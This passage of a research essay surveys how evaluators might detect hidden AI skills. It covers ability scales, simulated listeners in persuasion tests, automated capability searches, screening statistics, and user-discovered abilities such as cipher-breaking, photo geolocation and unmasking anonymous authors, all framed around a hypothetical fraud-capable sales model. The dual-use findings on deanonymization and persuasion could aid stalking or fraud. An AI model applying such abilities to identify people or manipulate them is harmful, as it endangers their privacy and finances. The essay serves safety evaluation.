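ADeLe is also less useful for social skills. Its published results for understanding minds rest on about 340 questions, compared with nearly 3,300 for logical reasoning, and those questions come from existing benchmarks, not conversations. Models that reason at length did better on this scale, yet OpenAI's o1 was no more persuasive than GPT-4o in short political messages. Before using ADeLe to predict how persuasive a model is, an evaluator would have to check whether its scales predict persuasiveness at all.

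A later paper, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), bases the levels on the share p of the world's population that could answer a question. The question's difficulty is −log(p). With base-10 logarithms, a question that one person in a thousand could answer is at level 3. Evaluators can then compare every score with human ability without hiring anyone, but the estimates of p rely partly on a language model. The formula also doesn't work beyond the human range, because a question that nobody can answer has p = 0 and no finite level.

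Finch's developer could use ADeLe to predict how a model with Finch's general abilities should perform, a test on the fraud pathway to measure how Finch actually performs, and FUSE to check whether it refuses. Even with all three, the developer would still need people for Finch to try to persuade.

### Simulated listeners

The cheapest alternative to recruiting thousands of people is to have language models play the listeners. Simulated conversations cost so little that an evaluator could screen every model on a leaderboard. The best evidence that this might work comes from ordinary survey experiments. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* had GPT-4 answer as the participants in 70 American experiments with 119,330 people. Its predictions of the effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting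 Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments published after GPT-4's training data ended.

But GPT-4 was better at ranking effects than at judging their size. It overestimated the effects by a factor of about two, according to the economist Steve Bickley. In a separate set of 15 very large experiments, the correlations were lower.

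Other researchers found much larger errors. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. The simulated effects were wrong by about 9 percentage points on average, which is twice the error of a simple regression and nearly as large as the whole effect of a persuasive frontier model. The simulations were worst at predicting behaviour, as opposed to beliefs, and fraud depends on behaviour. Li and Ji used three small, older models, so newer ones may be better.

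More realistic simulated answers didn't reliably lead to more accurate predictions of effects. Across countries, the correlation between realism and accuracy was only 0.10. This weakens the case made by *Ψ-Bench* (2026), in which a model judge gave a persuader similar scores whether the persuader talked to people or to simulations based on their profiles. Similar average scores don't show that the same persuader would rank first in tests with simulations as in tests with people.

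Simulated listeners are particularly poor at judging individual arguments. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested eight models on replies from ChangeMyView, half of which had changed the original poster's mind. The models were wrong about 41 to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models' judgments matched each other much more than they matched people's, so a panel of different models wouldn't correct the error.

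In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated 391 British participants individually. Five of the six main models showed no overall bias in predicting a person's final opinion when given their real starting opinion, but all six failed without it. The simulated opinions also changed more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts, and the models could not predict which comments people would find convincing. Anyone using simulated listeners should therefore at least start them from real people's opinions.

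The design of the listener can even determine which persuader wins. Moore and colleagues compared five frontier models with a program that only repeated, turn after turn, that the claim was true or false. The repeating program came second out of six against an ordinary simulated listener, and first against a listener that had a description of how its beliefs were connected. In one conversation, repetition raised a listener's belief from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments hardly changed it.

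Moore and colleagues also built a listener that calculates step by step how each argument should affect a set of connected beliefs. The repeating program came last against this listener. A language model rated the new listener's behaviour 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for the ordinary listener. But the new listener's final beliefs matched those of real people only slightly better than the other listeners' did.

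A persuader's success rate also depends heavily on the listeners. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), the same method of persuasion succeeded 89 to 100% of the time on three older simulated benchmarks and 37% of the time on a new one. The new benchmark is harder, but only tests with people can show whether it is also more accurate.

These errors could hide an isolated skill or make a model appear to have one it lacks. If Finch persuaded people with fresh arguments, simulated listeners might score it too low, while a model that only repeated itself could look like a highly skilled manipulator. The errors also make it harder to trust results like those of the four-billion-parameter Qwen persuader, which was trained and tested only on simulated listeners.

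*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes a test called APE that avoids the problem by counting how often a model tries to persuade a simulated user, whether or not it succeeds. This measures the model's propensity to persuade, so it would not show whether Finch is unusually good at selling.

A safer way to save money is to use simulations alongside people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* proposes treating a model's predictions as extra information in a human experiment. An evaluator would have the model predict each participant's answer, then adjust for that prediction as they would for the participant's initial opinion. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with the real answers, the number of people needed to detect a 3-point difference would fall from 700 to 525. Because real people would still be randomly assigned, poor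 predictions would save little money but would not create a false effect. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) reports that using only simulated copies of participants gave substantially biased estimates of the effects in two experiments, on organ donation and green energy.

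## Searching for skills nobody thought to test

An evaluator can't write a test for a skill nobody has thought of. People discover these skills mostly after release, when users try something that interests them. Researchers have also begun to automate the search by having one AI model invent tests for another.

### Old ciphers

In *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, Jaff (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model to pick an unsolved historical cipher and solve it. The model chose two lines of 32 numbers that Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish royalist, printed in 1653 after a series of 32 short passages. The first number in each line picks out a word in the first passage, the second number a word in the second passage, and so on. The first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for Charles II. Claude Fable 5.1 worked this out in 44 minutes. Jaff had spent months trying other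 frontier models on unsolved ciphers without a verified solution.

Dozens of solutions by other people followed. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. One solver, the engineer Carter Church, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a single prompt and a picture of a coded letter that Napoleon had ordered in 1809. The model deciphered it in six hours. Church told Live Science, in *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, that a wrong key would have essentially no chance of producing coherent text that fits the history.

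The skill seems to have improved quickly. Tomokiyo wrote on his blog, Cryptiana (2026), that an AI had failed at a puzzle he considered simple. Later that year, Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) tried GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on old encrypted postcards, which typically use simple substitution ciphers, and reported success on selected examples.

It is less clear that the models are better codebreakers than people. Nobody had read these messages for centuries, but Church points out that historians leave many ciphers unattended because they have more important problems. He thinks the Napoleonic letter could have taken weeks to decipher without digital tools. He and Jaff credit the models with persistence, and Jaff calls Urquhart's rule simple in hindsight. A fair comparison would give expert codebreakers and a model the same new ciphers and the same number of hours.

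The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses the model's hacking ability at length but does not mention historical ciphers. The omission is understandable, since deciphering Napoleon's letters is harmless. But within weeks, users found that the model could solve such ciphers, a skill the overview would not have led anyone to expect.

### Photographs and anonymous authors

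Working out where someone took a photograph is a more dangerous skill, because a stalker could use it. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed 60% of the pictures in one collection within a kilometre of the right spot, but only 19% in another. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 scored 48% and 15%. Either the skill declined while Anthropic's models improved in general, or the newer model was more cautious about answering.

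*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 was significantly more accurate than non-experts at locating privacy-sensitive images. Expert players of GeoGuessr, a game of locating street scenes, would be much harder to beat. In 2023, OpenAI had tested GPT-4V on naming cities, so the skill was not a complete surprise to developers. The image tests described for GPT-6 Astra measure whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests, not how well it can locate images.

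One recent example is the ability to identify anonymous writers. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested this with 15,136 unpublished reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, whose organisers knew who had written each one. The researchers gave a model one review at a time and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or other writing to compare. According to a Chinese news report by 一水 (2026), *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person 55.4% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4%. Accuracy was higher for writers the model was more familiar with, so a small model that remembers less of the internet would probably do worse.

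Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, compared models with people on an easier task. Twenty graduate researchers and two open models read the titles and abstracts of papers and chose the author from five candidates. The researchers ranked the right person first 11% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 42% and Llama3-70B about 40%. Gloire and Mitra call this nearly a fourfold improvement, but random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the models did about twice as well as chance. The researchers are a poor baseline because they did worse than chance, and something about the candidates or the scoring may have misled them. Both models are now well below the frontier, so this is the closest of these examples to a surprising skill in a weak model.

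Models can do more with web access. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and asked an AI agent to identify their owners. It identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each profile cost $1 to $4. These users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden. Lermen and colleagues think the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, and that the main change is the lower cost.

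Google DeepMind staff worked on the study of reviews, and an Anthropic researcher worked on the Hacker News study. So AI companies know about the skill, but this doesn't show that they test for it before each release.

Most of these discoveries involve frontier models. They show that users and outside researchers can find important skills that a short list of risks leaves out, but it is unclear whether any of the skills is isolated. A generally stronger and more persistent model might be better at all three tasks, and nobody has compared the results with what the models' general scores would predict.

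### Having one model test another

Users find skills by trying things, and a model can do that faster. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, built a program in which one model, the proposer, invents tasks for another, the subject:

1. The program keeps an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. The proposer sees a random sample from the archive and writes a new family of tasks, with instructions and a scoring rule. It tries them on the subject and adjusts the difficulty.
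3. The proposer compares the new tasks with the most similar ones in the archive and discards them if they aren't interestingly different.
4. The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times. Computer code scores answers that are simply right or wrong, and GPT-4o judges the rest.
5. The program files each task as a capability if the subject consistently succeeds, or as a failure if it consistently fails. The result goes into the archive, where it can prompt further tasks.
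6. At the end, software groups similar tasks, and the proposer writes a report on the most surprising successes and failures.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about 10 cents per task. The tasks ranged from legal interpretation to a 17-clue logic puzzle, which GPT-4o solved. The total includes tasks GPT-4o failed, so it is not a count of skills. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search was far from complete.

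Human reviewers recruited by Lu and colleagues judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed with theirs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement). The automatic judge was slightly too generous, and agreement was lower on tasks that the reviewers found very difficult. That lower agreement is a serious weakness in a search for superhuman skills, which would show up mainly on such tasks.

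The program has also examined a weak model, Llama3-8B. On the tasks written for GPT-4o, almost all of its strengths were also strengths of GPT-4o, though the gap between the two was smaller in imaginative writing. A new search tailored to Llama3-8B produced 1,395 tasks and many revealing failures, such as being unable to rotate a small grid of numbers. This is mild evidence that isolated skills are rare in small general models. But Finch, the invented sales model, would have looked ordinary, because the comparison averaged results over large groups of tasks, which could hide one exceptional skill, and every task was a single exchange of text.

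### Steering the search

Trying tasks at random wastes effort if most of them reveal nothing. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 78 capabilities and write 8,529 tasks. When they checked 180 by hand, they agreed with the automatic verification 91.7% of the time. Their method maps the capabilities so that similar ones are close together. It tests a few, estimates the scores of their neighbours, and then tests whichever capability would most reduce the uncertainty.

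This saves a lot of testing if neighbouring capabilities have similar scores, as Afkanpour and colleagues assume. An isolated skill violates that assumption. Suppose Finch has scored about 30 on writing advertisements, product descriptions and single persuasive messages. Long sales conversations would be close to these on the map, so the evaluator would predict another 30 with some confidence and test something else. Afkanpour and colleagues suggest a different rule for finding a model's strengths, which favours capabilities with a high estimated score or a very uncertain one, but it would also miss Finch's talent because the estimate for long sales conversations would be neither high nor very uncertain.

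In a 2026 successor, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues changed the models as well as the tasks. They merged the parameters of small models to make new ones, and kept those that did well on tasks where other good models failed. Between them, three models with seven billion parameters each answered slightly more benchmark questions than GPT-4o did. This is weak evidence of isolated skills, because a question counted as answered if any of the three got it right, while GPT-4o had one attempt. Asking one ordinary small model three times worked almost as well.

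Dai and colleagues' program also removes tasks that no current model can solve, since many are faulty or impossible. An evaluator looking for new skills should keep those tasks and retry them on later models. Tomokiyo's list of ciphers was useful because it contained problems that everyone had failed to solve but whose answers people could check.

Much of the related work looks for weaknesses. *ProbeLLM* (2026), for example, automatically searches for ways a model fails. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) also looks for concepts that benchmarks neglect, by examining a model's internal activity. This could suggest new subjects to test, but the method detects only concepts that its tool for reading the activity can represent.

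### How many tasks a search needs

Suppose that one task in 1,000 would reveal a hidden skill. If an evaluator draws tasks at random, the chance of finding the skill in n tasks is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of detecting the skill is 63% with 1,000 tasks and 95% with 3,000. If the model succeeds at the revealing task only half the time, the chance with 1,000 tasks falls to 39%. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, so it doesn't apply to a thousand variations on algebra, which would be almost useless for finding a skill at fraud.

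The evaluator must also recognise a revealing result, and a correct answer is surprising only if the model was expected to fail. One quick screen is to give the model many small tests and look for scores far above those of models with similar general ability. Suppose there are 500 skills with ten questions each, and models at this level usually get 30% right. Seven or more correct answers out of ten would be a reason to look closer. A model with no special skill would score that high on about 1% of the tests, so the evaluator should expect about five false alarms even if the model is not unusually good at any of the 500 skills.

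If the model also has one real isolated skill and would answer 85% of such questions correctly, the screen has a 95% chance of catching it. The evaluator then has about six alarms, one of which is real. Retesting each flagged skill with 100 new questions, again at a 1% false alarm rate, would leave an average of 0.05 false alarms. The whole search takes about 5,600 questions, compared with 50,000 for testing all 500 skills with 100 questions each. The second round needs new questions because a fault in the first set, such as answers that had leaked into the training data, would produce the same false alarm again.

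The second round can't recover a skill that the first one missed. If the model would get 60% of the questions right, which is still twice the expected score, it has only a 38% chance of reaching seven out of ten. Lowering the bar to six raises that chance to 63% and the number of false alarms to about 24. The extra follow-up tests would take about 1,900 more questions, which is usually worthwhile. A search should therefore start with a lenient round and follow it with a strict one.

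The Open LLM Leaderboard has about 4,000 entries, so five false alarms per entry would total 20,000. A second round of testing would leave about 200 false alarms, and a third about two.

This kind of screen suits skills whose answers a computer can check, such as decoding ciphers, working out where a photograph was taken and identifying who wrote a text. It is much less useful for persuasion, because ten conversations with people would reveal almost nothing and simulated listeners are unreliable.

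### Watching what users do

A popular model's users try far more tasks than any evaluator could. If one conversation in a million reveals a new skill, a service that handles ten million conversations a day will have about ten that do, but the developer still has to notice them.

OpenAI says it continues to monitor its safety categories after launch, and it checks for misaligned behaviour whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools outside the company. Both kinds of monitoring start from a description of what to look for, so they are poorly suited to discovering new skills. A developer could instead group conversations by subject, without a fixed list, and look for sudden growth or for users who keep returning to a task that earlier models couldn't do. A surge of people uploading pictures of old ciphers would have stood out in September. The developer would have to analyse private conversations, although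 it could begin with automatic summaries that leave out names.

Developers can also follow hobbyists, competition organisers and professional forums. This takes few resources and also works for models that people run on their own computers. But people publicise discoveries they are proud of, as Church did when he announced his solution on social media. A fraudster who discovered Finch's talent would have good reason to keep it secret.

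Monitoring is least effective for weak models. Small models have fewer users, and those users are less likely to try ambitious tasks. If only 1,000 people download a model and each has 100 conversations with it, a skill that appears once in a million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing. Even if it does, the user may not realise that the result is unusual.

### Blind spots that models and people share

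A model that proposes tests has learned from human writing, including the benchmarks and safety reports that evaluators already know, so it is likely to start with hacking and biological weapons when asked for dangerous skills. It may also be unable to write a fair test of a skill it lacks, because it doesn't know the right answers. Afkanpour and colleagues list the proposing model's errors and systematic biases as a limitation of their method, and suggest using a panel of different models.

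Some evidence suggests that a panel of models would help. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the proposer, the new searcher produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. These covered most of the same subjects as GPT-4o's and added more unusual ones, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echoes. But different models can make the same mistakes. Gloire and Mitra found that combining Qwen and Llama hardly improved their ability to identify authors, because the two models tended to favour the same candidates.

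Evaluators can reduce this problem by taking some tasks from sources that no model chose. The conference reviews made a good test because the organisers held thousands of answers that had never been public. Lists of unsolved problems, occupational handbooks and complaints to consumer agencies could provide more tasks. Court records of fraud describe victims who spent hours talking to the person who defrauded them, so evaluators could test Finch in a long conversation.
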